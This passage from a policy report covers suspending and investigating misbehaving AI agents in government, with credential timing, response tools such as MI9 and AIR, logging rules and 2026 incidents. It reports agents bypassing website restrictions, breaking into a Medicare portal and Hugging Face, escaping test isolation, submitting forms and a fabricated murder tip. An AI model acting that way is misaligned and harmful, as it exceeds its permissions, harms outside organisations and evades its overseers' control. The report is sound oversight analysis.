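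3. Close its open connections, because a database may keep serving a connection that the agent opened before it lost access.
4. Replace any fixed password or key that the agent could read, including those that belong to other programs.
5. Repeat the process for every sub-agent.

The second step is the reason to use short-lived tokens. If a database checks only the signature and expiry time, an agent with a 60-minute token may keep working for an hour after the administrator has disabled its identity. A five-minute token limits this to five minutes. A fixed key with no expiry date works until somebody replaces it.

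Short token lifetimes also have drawbacks. Each instance has to renew a five-minute token at least 12 times an hour, and if the central server goes down for longer than five minutes, every agent that relies on it stops. Short lifetimes don't help if the administrator forgets the first step, because the server will keep issuing new tokens to the faulty agent.

### How many actions get through

How many actions an agent takes after a fault begins depends on how fast it acts and on four delays: the time to detect the fault, the time to decide whether to suspend the agent, the time for the order to reach the systems that enforce it, and the time left before the agent's credentials expire.

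Actions = rate × (detection + decision + delivery + remaining credential life)

Suppose that the benefits agency takes 20 minutes to detect a fault, 15 to decide and 5 to deliver the order.

| Arrangement | Delays in minutes | Total | Writes at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute credentials | 20 + 15 + 5 + 60 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 5-minute credentials | 20 + 15 + 5 + 5 | 45 | 900 |
| 5-minute credentials and automatic suspension | 20 + 0 + 5 + 5 | 30 | 600 |

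If staff need two minutes to check each write, checking 2,000 writes takes about 67 hours and checking 600 takes 20 hours. Most of the improvement comes from the shorter-lived credentials, which don't require anyone to make a judgement on the night.

The table gives worst cases, in which every instance renewed its token just before the order arrived. If instances renew at different times, their tokens have about half their life left on average, and the three totals fall to 1,400, 850 and 550.

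In the last arrangement, 400 of the 600 writes happen before the fault is detected. Cutting detection from 20 minutes to 5 would halve the total to 300. If detection takes days, as it did in AISI's July hacking test, the other delays hardly matter. With a three-day detection delay, five-minute credentials would prevent only 1,100 of more than 86,400 writes.

The agency could also use the frequency limits that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Suppose the first alarm automatically caps the agent at 2 writes a minute, and the case database enforces the cap within 5 minutes. Even with 60-minute credentials, the agent would make 500 writes before the cap and 150 in the remaining 75 minutes, for a total of 650 instead of 2,000. Claims would slow down for a while but wouldn't stop, so the agency could apply the cap on a fairly weak alarm.

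### Tests of automatic responses

Two research teams have built software that responds to an agent's misbehaviour without waiting for a person. Neither tested it in a government agency.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a system they developed at the bank Barclays. It reads a running log of the agent's plans, tool calls and messages and compares the sequence with rules. One rule might be that a manager must approve any bank transfer within 60 seconds. (Unless something holds the transfer in the meantime, the money will have gone by the time the software notices that nobody approved it.) When the agent breaks a rule, MI9 can respond at four levels:

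- It monitors the agent more closely and asks a person to approve risky decisions.
- It lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans until someone has reviewed them.
- It removes certain tools or makes them read-only.
- It moves the agent to a closed environment where the tools return realistic answers but do nothing.

An agent that loses its tools could ask a sub-agent to do the work, so MI9 can take the same permissions from the sub-agents. Wang and colleagues reserve termination for cases where these measures fail. They point out that stopping a trading agent in the middle of a deal may leave the bank exposed to losses that the agent was about to hedge. One weakness of the fourth level is that an agent may behave well only because it has noticed the simulation.

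In tests on 1,033 invented scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of rule violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. But it blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations as they happened, while the other two blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. At those rates, a benefits agency using MI9 would have a record of nearly every bad payment its system attempted, but would still make about four in ten of them.

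Even those results may be too favourable. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the outcomes, so no agent acted on a real system, and a violation written by one Gemini model may be unusually easy for another to recognise. Wang and colleagues also chose to let some violations through when log entries arrive late, because they think that halting legitimate work by mistake often does more harm than missing a violation. That might be true for a bank, but an agency that expects large harm from a missed violation should accept more mistaken halts.

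The other system works from inside the agent. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) lets developers write rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, the incident to look for and the steps to fix it. In one example, the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. Under the rule, it must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. The agent then abandons its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

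The tests covered three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home and one used a web browser. The agents were given risky tasks, and the results cover only those in which an incident occurred.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that allowed a repair |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 |
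| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The repair rate for the simulated home is about 94% on these counts and 92% elsewhere in the same paper, both slightly below the 95% given in its introduction. For the coding agent, repair was possible in only 7 of the 25 categories of incident. Once an agent has posted a confidential file online, nobody can take it back.

AIR was fast, taking 7 to 12 seconds on average to detect an incident and another 11 to 26 to deal with it. At 20 writes a minute, the benefits agent's other instances could make at most 13 more writes in that time. But AIR detects only the incidents that somebody has written a rule for, and it checks after each action, so the first bad payment always goes through.

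The checks raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, there would be about a 43% chance of seeing none in the test, and 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 100 false alarms. The checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

The main problem with using AIR for suspension is that the agent itself decides whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair. This could work for a double payment caused by a slow database, but not for an agent that falsifies its records. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the agent refer cases to a person when it is unsure of its own judgement, which is sensible but still relies on the agent's report. The agency should give the power to suspend to a separate program that the agent can't alter, and use checks like AIR's to catch simpler faults earlier.

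An agency should write down the repair steps before it needs them, whatever software it chooses and whoever carries out the repair. When the researchers deleted these steps and the agent in the simulated home had to work out its own, its success rate fell from 92% to 81%.

### Falling back to staff or another model

People still need their benefits while the agent is off, so the agency could divide the work by urgency. Its ordinary payment software could keep paying existing claimants last month's amount, staff could handle new claims from people with no other income, and the remaining claims could wait a few days.

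Keeping the service running while the agent is stopped requires staff who still know how to process a claim. An agency that cut its caseworkers when it introduced the agent has lost the people who could review the agent's work and take over from it, so the next failure will use up part of the money it saved. An agency can test its fallback by switching the agent off on an ordinary working day and counting how many claims the staff can clear.

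A second model is faster than people and may avoid a fault in the first model. But if the problem comes from the agency's instructions, or from a letter with hidden commands, the second model may make the same mistake. The agency needs to have tested the replacement before the emergency.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's products

In 2026 the US government unintentionally tested how quickly agencies can replace a model. Nobody had accused the model, Anthropic's Claude, of misbehaving; the government and the company were in a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wouldn't allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those already using it up to six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's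 *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

Office tools were easy to replace. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, told them the same day that it was disabling the tool and would preserve their history. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers who used Claude to write code moved to OpenAI's and Google's tools, and a spokesman said the change had "proceeded easily". The State Department had built its internal chatbot, StateChat, to run on several models, so it could remove one. NASA was less prepared. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes two chatbots there, one in a pilot and one still planned, that had no obvious alternative model.

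StateChat's switch was quick but lowered its quality. It moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and had information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. That is tolerable for summarising and translating documents, but a benefits agent that fell back to such a model could apply outdated rules unless the agency supplied the current ones with every claim.

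The armed forces found it much harder. When the dispute began, Anthropic was the only AI company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified systems. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude. Replacing the model therefore meant rebuilding part of the platform. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said its leaders had realised they might be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

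A Pentagon memo of March 6 gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and that she would consider them only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and only with a plan to reduce the risk. The deadline was September 2, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the move was still going on. In October, about seven months after the order, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the Pentagon said it no longer used the products.

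Replacement therefore took days for a chatbot or a coding assistant and about seven months for systems built around one model. The seven months don't reflect the engineering alone, because the military was using Claude in a war with Iran and Anthropic was fighting the government in court. The Pentagon also had an easier task than an agency whose agent has started deleting its logs, because it could keep using the old model while it built the replacement. That agency would have to do without the agent until the rebuilding was finished.

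The ban was also partly temporary. On August 27 a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over the wider restrictions. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own exclusion of the company by two votes to one. By mid-September civilian agencies could again get Claude through a government-wide deal. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that the deal would run until October 31. Any agency that had thrown away its prompts and settings in March would have had to write them again. Storing them costs little, as does storing those of an agent that the agency has suspended and may later restore.

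### A chatbot that stayed online

Sometimes an agency has a good fallback and still doesn't stop the system. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 journalists at The Markup found that it was giving illegal advice, for example that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The city could have sent people back to its website and telephone line, but it kept the chatbot running and added warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to close it, partly to save money.

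The difficulty of replacing the chatbot explains little of the nearly two-year delay between the first reports and that announcement. A warning label is about as mild as closer monitoring, since the wrong answers stay in place and users still have to catch them. The city could have taken a middle course by blocking questions about employment and housing law until the chatbot could answer them correctly.

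### Undoing what the agent did

Restoring the benefits agency's case database from a backup made before the fault would erase caseworkers' changes since then as well as the agent's. If the agent made 2,000 writes in 100 minutes and caseworkers made 500, a full restore would erase all 2,500.

Reversing only the agent's changes is better than a full restore. To make this possible, the database has to record which instance made each change, when, and the previous value. Staff can then put back the old values one by one or in groups. Nextgov/FCW's *When AI agents go rogue, the federal government needs reversible resilience*, a commentary by an executive at the data-recovery company Rubrik, urges agencies to buy and regularly test this kind of selective rollback. It also argues that agencies shouldn't use a system for sensitive work if they can't audit, explain and reverse what it does. The executive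 has an obvious commercial interest in the first recommendation, but he is probably right, given how bad a full restore is.

Selective reversal corrects the agent's wrong entries but not the decisions based on them, a problem the commentary doesn't address. Suppose the agent wrongly recorded a claimant as employed, and a caseworker relied on that entry to end her housing support. Changing the entry back to "unemployed" doesn't restore the support. Staff have to trace what people or programs did with each wrong entry, and the longer the fault lasted, the further they have to look.

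Payments are easier to stop than to recover. If the agency sends them to the bank in one batch each evening, staff can remove that day's bad payments before anyone receives them. Instant payments would normally be better for claimants but would remove this safeguard. One compromise is to pay routine amounts at once and hold unusual ones until evening.

The agency shouldn't let the suspended agent do any of the reversing, even though that may be quickest. An agent that misread the claims the first time could misread them again, and its changes would alter the evidence.

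### People who were wrongly refused

Correcting a database doesn't by itself pay claimants what they are owed. If the agent wrongly refused a claim, the agency should reconsider it without waiting for an appeal, because some claimants won't know the machine made a mistake and others won't have the time or confidence to challenge it. OMB requires a human review or an appeal where appropriate, but this mainly helps people who ask.

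Michigan's experience with an older kind of automation shows how slow a remedy can be. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. A later state review of about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. By then, the state had seized wages and tax refunds from many of the people accused. In 2022, seven years after it stopped deciding cases that way, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

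The benefits agency could do better by settling the terms in advance. It would reopen every refusal the agent issued after the fault began, pay what it owed from the date of the original claim, and suspend any debt collection that relied on the agent's findings. Where the law allows, it would also cover losses the mistake directly caused, such as a late fee on rent. Overpaid claimants are a harder case, because the money is public and they may have spent it in good faith. The agency could waive small sums and recover larger ones slowly.

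For a chatbot like MyCity, even a generous scheme would miss most of the people affected. A shopkeeper who followed its advice about tips may not have given a name, and the workers who lost their tips as a result never used the chatbot.

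## Preserving evidence and notifying those affected

Repairs can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. When staff at the benefits agency restore a claimant's old bank details, they overwrite the incorrect ones, and when technicians reinstall the agent, they erase its working files. Somebody has to copy the important records before repairs begin.

### What to save

The agency would need at least the following.

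| Evidence | What it can help to establish | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which other systems may share the fault, and what to test | The developer; the agency may know only the model's name |
| Instructions, including earlier versions | Whether the agency told the agent to do it | The agency |
| Conversations and tool records, with times | What the agent did, and in what order | The agency, if it switched the logs on |
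| Retrieved documents | Whether hidden instructions hijacked the agent | The agency |
| Credentials used, and their permissions at the time | Which systems the agent could reach, and whether it used a password nobody gave it | The agency and the owners of connected systems |
| Stored memory | Whether an earlier session influenced this one | The agency, or the developer if it hosts the memory |
| Server-side records | Whether the developer's filters raised an alarm, or the model had just changed | The developer |

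The agency's software should save any version number that comes back with each reply, as well as the model's name, because a developer can change the version without changing the name. It should also save the exact text it passed to the model. A claimant can replace an uploaded letter the next day, and a letter can contain white text on a white background that the agent reads but a caseworker doesn't see.

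Conversation logs may not exist unless somebody turned them on. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells administrators to enable logs of prompts and replies, and a separate audit log for conversations with agents built in Copilot Studio. Without these logs, an agency would know from its database that an agent changed a claimant's bank details, but would have little to explain why.

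Staff should store the copies where the agent's account can't change them. They should also record a hash of each file, a short string calculated from its contents, so they can detect any later changes. The copies will include claimants' medical and financial details, so the agency should restrict access to them and should delete them once the review, any appeals and the legal retention periods are over.

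### What only the developer has

An agency that uses a hosted model normally has no right to the developer's own records unless its contract provides one. It should ask for these terms before the agent starts work:

- the developer's logs of the agency's requests, including filter decisions and internal alarms
- any reasoning the model wrote before its reply, which developers often hide or summarise
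- a record of changes to the model or its filters
- continued access to the version involved, even if the developer retires it
- a warning if other customers report the same fault

Continued access to the same version lets investigators run it again from the same point, as Anthropic did with the AISI hacking test. If the developer has withdrawn that version, investigators can test only its successor, which may not have the fault.

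Preserving evidence can conflict with privacy. Some customers have the developer delete their prompts immediately, which protects claimants' data but also removes evidence. As a compromise, the developer could keep the logs for a fixed period, encrypted with a key that only the agency holds.

The Pentagon has long had a comparable clause in its contracts. Companies that suffer a cyber incident involving certain defence information must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the department can request them. The preservation duty in the AI Kill Switch Act would begin only after an emergency order. Without a contract term, an agency's inspector general could still subpoena the records, but the developer may have deleted them by then.

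### Stopping the agent without losing its running state

Stopping an AI agent quickly can erase whatever it held in the machine's memory. Investigators of ordinary hacks value a machine's memory because malicious software may exist nowhere else. For an AI agent, the memory contains the conversation so far, the actions the agent was about to take, its temporary files and the list of helper agents it had started.

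Ending an AI system's process erases any conversation kept only in memory, but this matters less if the agency has logged every message as it happened. A language model works out its reply from the text it receives, so investigators who have that text, the settings and the same model version can run it again. The model may answer differently each time, but a hundred replays would show roughly how often it makes the same mistake.

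Suppose copying the memory takes ten minutes. If the agent stays connected in the meantime, it makes another 200 writes, which would take staff nearly seven hours to check at two minutes each. The agency can avoid most of this by doing things in the right order:

1. Turn off the software that restarts or cleans up stalled instances, since it could wipe the memory.
2. Cut the agent off from everything it can change, by blocking its network traffic, disabling its account and freezing queued payments.
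3. Copy the memory and temporary files of the flagged instance, and of one that seemed normal for comparison.
4. End the processes.

A prepared script could carry out the first two steps in seconds. If the agency can't cut the agent off within five minutes, it should end every instance and accept the loss of evidence. The five-minute limit is a judgement, and it should be less than a minute for an agent that is sending medical files to strangers.

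The benefits agency shouldn't leave its agent connected in order to watch it, as security teams sometimes do with an intruder, because any harm it did would fall on claimants. If the agency needs to see what the agent would do next, it can run the agent in a closed environment like MI9's.

### What OMB's logging memorandum covers

US civilian agencies already have to keep some of these records. On May 22, 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). It replaced a 2021 memorandum that, in his view, made agencies store large amounts of data with no clear use. The new rules apply to every information system that an agency owns or operates, or that someone else operates for it, except national security systems and certain other defence and intelligence systems.

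At a minimum, the logs must help an agency work out:

- which identity performed an operation
- which records somebody opened, changed or destroyed
- who gained or lost privileges
- which network addresses were involved
- how much data an incident affected, and of what type

Every log needs accurate timestamps. If an agency knows or suspects that an intruder has got into its network, it must give CISA and the FBI its logs on request, as far as the law allows.

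Vought mentions AI only as something attackers use and as a tool for analysing logs, and doesn't mention AI agents, prompts or model outputs. M-26-14 still covers the benefits agent, because the agent is part of an agency information system, but it treats the agent much like any other account. The logs would show that this account changed a claimant's bank details at 2:14 a.m., but M-26-14 wouldn't require them to include the letter the agent had just read, its instructions or the model version. If every instance logs in with the same account, the logs may not show which instance made the change.

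It is less clear whether the rules extend to the developer's servers. A developer that runs a dedicated copy of the model for the agency arguably operates a system on the agency's behalf, but one that sells the same service to everybody could argue that it doesn't.

The memorandum is also inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs. Its baseline requires logs to be searchable (ready for immediate use) for six months and retrievable, after some preparation, for a year. But its deadlines apply to levels on a separate maturity scale. The highest level with a deadline requires only three months of searchable logs, and the next level requires six months but has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still fall short of the baseline.

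Those deadlines run from August 20, when CISA published the Logging Reference Architecture, its guidance on how to design the logs. Agencies had until November 18 to submit their plans, according to *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026). By December 18 they must reach the first level, at which the required logs cover at least half of a system's hardware and software. They have until July 2027 to cover 90% and to start hashing the logs regularly. An agency whose agent misbehaves this winter may therefore comply fully and still have no logs from the machine involved.

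CISA's guidance covers cloud services, applications and user identities, among other things, but Edwards lists no category for AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA treats the output of AI that analyses logs as derived data, not as an authoritative record, and wants agencies to preserve its link to the original record. The benefits agency could apply the same principle to its agent's case notes. A note that reads "income checked" shows only that the agent reported a check, so the authoritative record is the database's log of the income lookup, if there is one.

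### Who must be told, and how quickly

Most reporting rules for AI apply to developers, so an agency that finds a fault in its own AI agent has to rely mainly on older computer security rules.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal incident reporting | The agency | CISA | 1 hour after its main security team identifies the incident | In force |
| Federal reporting of major incidents | The agency | Congress | 7 days after it has a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred | In force |
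| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The developer of a high-risk system | The national regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Effectively postponed to December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
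| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Ortega's proposal | The developer | A government agency | 24 hours | Proposal |

Suppose the benefits agent opens 3,000 medical files without a reason. The one-hour limit applies if the agency accepts that this is an incident, which it might not do if the agent used its own valid account. Congress might not hear of it within seven days, because OMB's guidance automatically treats a breach as major only if it affects the personal information of at least 100,000 people. Below that number, the agency has to judge how much harm is likely.

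California's law wouldn't apply, because its "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law, as amended this year, follows California's closely.

The same event would probably count in Europe once the rules take effect, because the AI Act treats a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident". The agency would have to inform the developer immediately, and the developer would have up to 15 days to report the incident to the authorities. Until it has told them, Article 73 also bars the developer from altering the system during an investigation in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. None of the other reporting rules in the table protects evidence in this way.

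A longer deadline allows a fuller report, but the report may then arrive too late to act on. Article 73 deals with this by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. Ortega's 24-hour limit would be workable if it also allowed an incomplete first report.

None of these rules requires a developer to tell the government body whose website its agent broke into, or an agency that uses the same model. The benefits agency can write into its contract that the developer must tell it about such incidents. When its own agent is at fault, the agency should call the developer first, because the developer may be about to delete its logs. It should then call CISA within the hour, and after that other agencies that use the model. It should write to claimants as soon as staff know whose records the agent accessed. Federal law requires an agency to notify people without unreasonable delay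 if it has exposed their personal data, but someone whose claim the agent wrongly refused may get only the standard refusal letter.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation broke into an Australian government website that reports Medicare statistics. Australia had given the agent no authority that it could suspend, but it still needed to preserve evidence and inform those affected.

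The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions. It ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own, according to EFE's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

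| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into non-public parts of the portal |
| August | OpenAI finds out, during a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| September 15 | Services Australia reports the email to the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement becomes public in Australia |
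| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI gave notice 84 days after its agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, based on dates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). For the first 44 to 74 days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It then waited another 10 to 40 days before giving notice. A strict notification law could have shortened only that wait.

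Monitoring could have shortened the first delay. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also testified that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that this let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

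Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. This reason has some merit, since a company that reports every oddity will send out many false alarms. But the affected body holds half of the evidence in its own server logs, and it won't know to preserve them unless someone tells it. Kwon now accepts that it is better to give notice with partial information.

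Services Australia contributed to the delay by taking five days to pass on the email, perhaps because it had gone to a general mailbox. Agencies would do well to publish an address for such reports and have someone monitor it day and night.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The main harm from the delay was that for nearly three months the government didn't know an outsider had read credentials on the server and left files there, so it had no reason to replace the credentials or check the files. If Services Australia had kept searchable logs for only three months, which would satisfy the deadlines in M-26-14, the first logs would have expired about a week after the notice arrived.

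OpenAI appears to have had no legal duty to notify. Australia had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, although in October its government was considering a requirement, which Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI would welcome. Australia's data breach law concerns personal information. California's law would not have required notification either, because nobody died or was hurt and the agent's search for health statistics posed no catastrophic risk.

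### US government websites

OpenAI's review soon found that its models had also visited American websites. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that on September 25 the company said it had notified "dozens" of organisations about its models' activity. By the time of the Australian hearing, the number was over 100. The models involved were again agents in training and testing, not systems that a US agency had deployed.

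Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes three cases. One agent used login details it had found online to get Census Bureau data that was already public. Others posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum. In the third case, one or more agents tried to break into the Education Department's civil rights website and failed. OpenAI confirmed the first two cases and said neither was a breach. It was still investigating the third. The Education Department found no sign that its website or databases had been affected.

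Outside researchers, including staff of Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI behaviour, discovered the Education Department case. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a basic "SQL injection", an attempt to slip database commands into a website's input. The researchers worked from public records at urlquery.net and at Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive whose page-saving feature the agents used to send requests. They also found a failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada, and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states. They found no case in which an agent obtained non-public information.

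Requests sent through an archive would probably appear in a department's logs under the archive's address. M-26-14 requires agencies to record network addresses, but the archive's address wouldn't identify the developer. The researchers also couldn't link some of the activity to OpenAI with certainty, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*.

The agencies seem to have lost little from the delay beyond the time they spent checking their systems. It has been more expensive for OpenAI, which is spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of old data to find out what its agents did. No reporting law appears to have required OpenAI to tell the three agencies. The agencies must report a potential compromise to CISA within an hour of identifying it, but retrieving public data probably doesn't count as one, and a failed attack may not either.

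### Forms on live government websites

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also acted on outside websites in ways it hadn't intended, including sites run by federal, state and local agencies. The models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. In one test, a model couldn't use the practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but didn't name the outside bodies, partly because some had asked it not to.

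The State Department said a Claude model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through its public form. It said that it had processed none of them and that nobody had broken into its systems. Anthropic notified the department on October 8. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026.

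If the 19 forms date from August 2026, the department heard about them within about ten weeks, when its logs should still have been searchable. If they date from August 2025, it heard about them after about 14 months, and M-26-14 requires agencies to keep logs retrievable for only a year.

A false tip sent to Philadelphia's police could have done more harm. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder, made up a sighting near the scene and submitted it. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content for its task. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it. Anthropic didn't find the submission until September 28, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. Without the filter, detectives could have spent those weeks following a false lead.

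Again, no reporting statute seems to have applied. Notice came nine days after discovery, which would have missed a 72-hour deadline like New York's but met a 15-day deadline like California's. Both laws, however, concern far more serious events.

The Trump administration responded the same day through the Super Intelligence Force, a new body under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force announced that AI companies must promptly disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate with those affected and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its statement said. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reported that the force wouldn't tolerate late notices and expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement.

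This demand fills a gap because it covers notice to the people and bodies affected, even when nobody has died. But the force announced no penalties or means of enforcement, and "promptly" is vague enough to mean an hour or a fortnight. Anthropic found a false murder tip on a Monday and reported it on the Wednesday of the following week, and a company that did the same could still claim to have complied.

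## How an investigation and formal review would work

Once the agency has switched off the benefits agent and copied its records, it has to find out why the agent misbehaved and decide what to do about it. No government appears to have set up such a review for its own AI systems, so most of the procedure below is a proposal. The best-documented investigation so far followed a company's test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

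### Four possible causes

Suppose the benefits agent opens medical files that its claims don't require. The cause could be an outside attack, such as hidden commands in a letter that a claimant uploaded. It could be a configuration error, such as a search tool that opens the medical file whenever the agent asks for the claim. It could be a bad instruction, either from the agency, which told the agent to be thorough, or from a caseworker who wanted to read about her neighbour. Or the model may tend to open whatever it can access, in any system that uses it.

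Logs can settle some cases, but a suspicious letter in the file doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. To check, investigators can replay the episode in a closed copy of the system with invented records. They load the same model version, instructions and documents, and let the agent continue from just before the fault. They then repeat the run, changing one thing at a time to see what affects the agent's behaviour.

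| Cause | What the tests would show | What to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attack | The fault stops when investigators remove a letter or message from outside | The stolen credential, or access to whatever carried the attack, until staff have closed the route |
| Configuration error | The fault stops when they correct a setting, and other models go wrong in the same set-up | The faulty tool or permission |
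| Bad instruction | The fault stops when they change the instruction, and other models that receive it also go wrong | The AI system until somebody has rewritten the instruction, and the caseworker's account if she misused the agent |
| Tendency of the model | The fault continues with other instructions and tools, and appears in other systems that use the model | Every use of the model for work with similar risks |

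A wrong diagnosis can lead the agency to pay for replacing a sound model when the agent was actually hijacked through a letter. The agency can also mistakenly blame the letter for a tendency of the model, in which case the agent will repeat the behaviour even without such a letter.

Investigators can be too quick to blame a configuration error. An overly broad permission explains how an agent could open files it shouldn't have, but not why it did. If investigators only remove that permission, the agent may misuse another.

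One replay proves little, and even 200 may not be enough. If a repaired system handles 200 ordinary claims without a fault, its true fault rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For an agency with 10,000 sessions a day, that would mean up to 150 faulty sessions daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or ten sessions a day, would take about 3,000 runs without a fault. Even then, the agent might behave differently in a test copy of the service than in the real one.

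### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into practice software through one specified flaw. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which measures what advanced models can do, carried out the review with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

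OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | After a security alert, on-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that it needn't stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server, and take it offline |
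| July 7 | The tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face |

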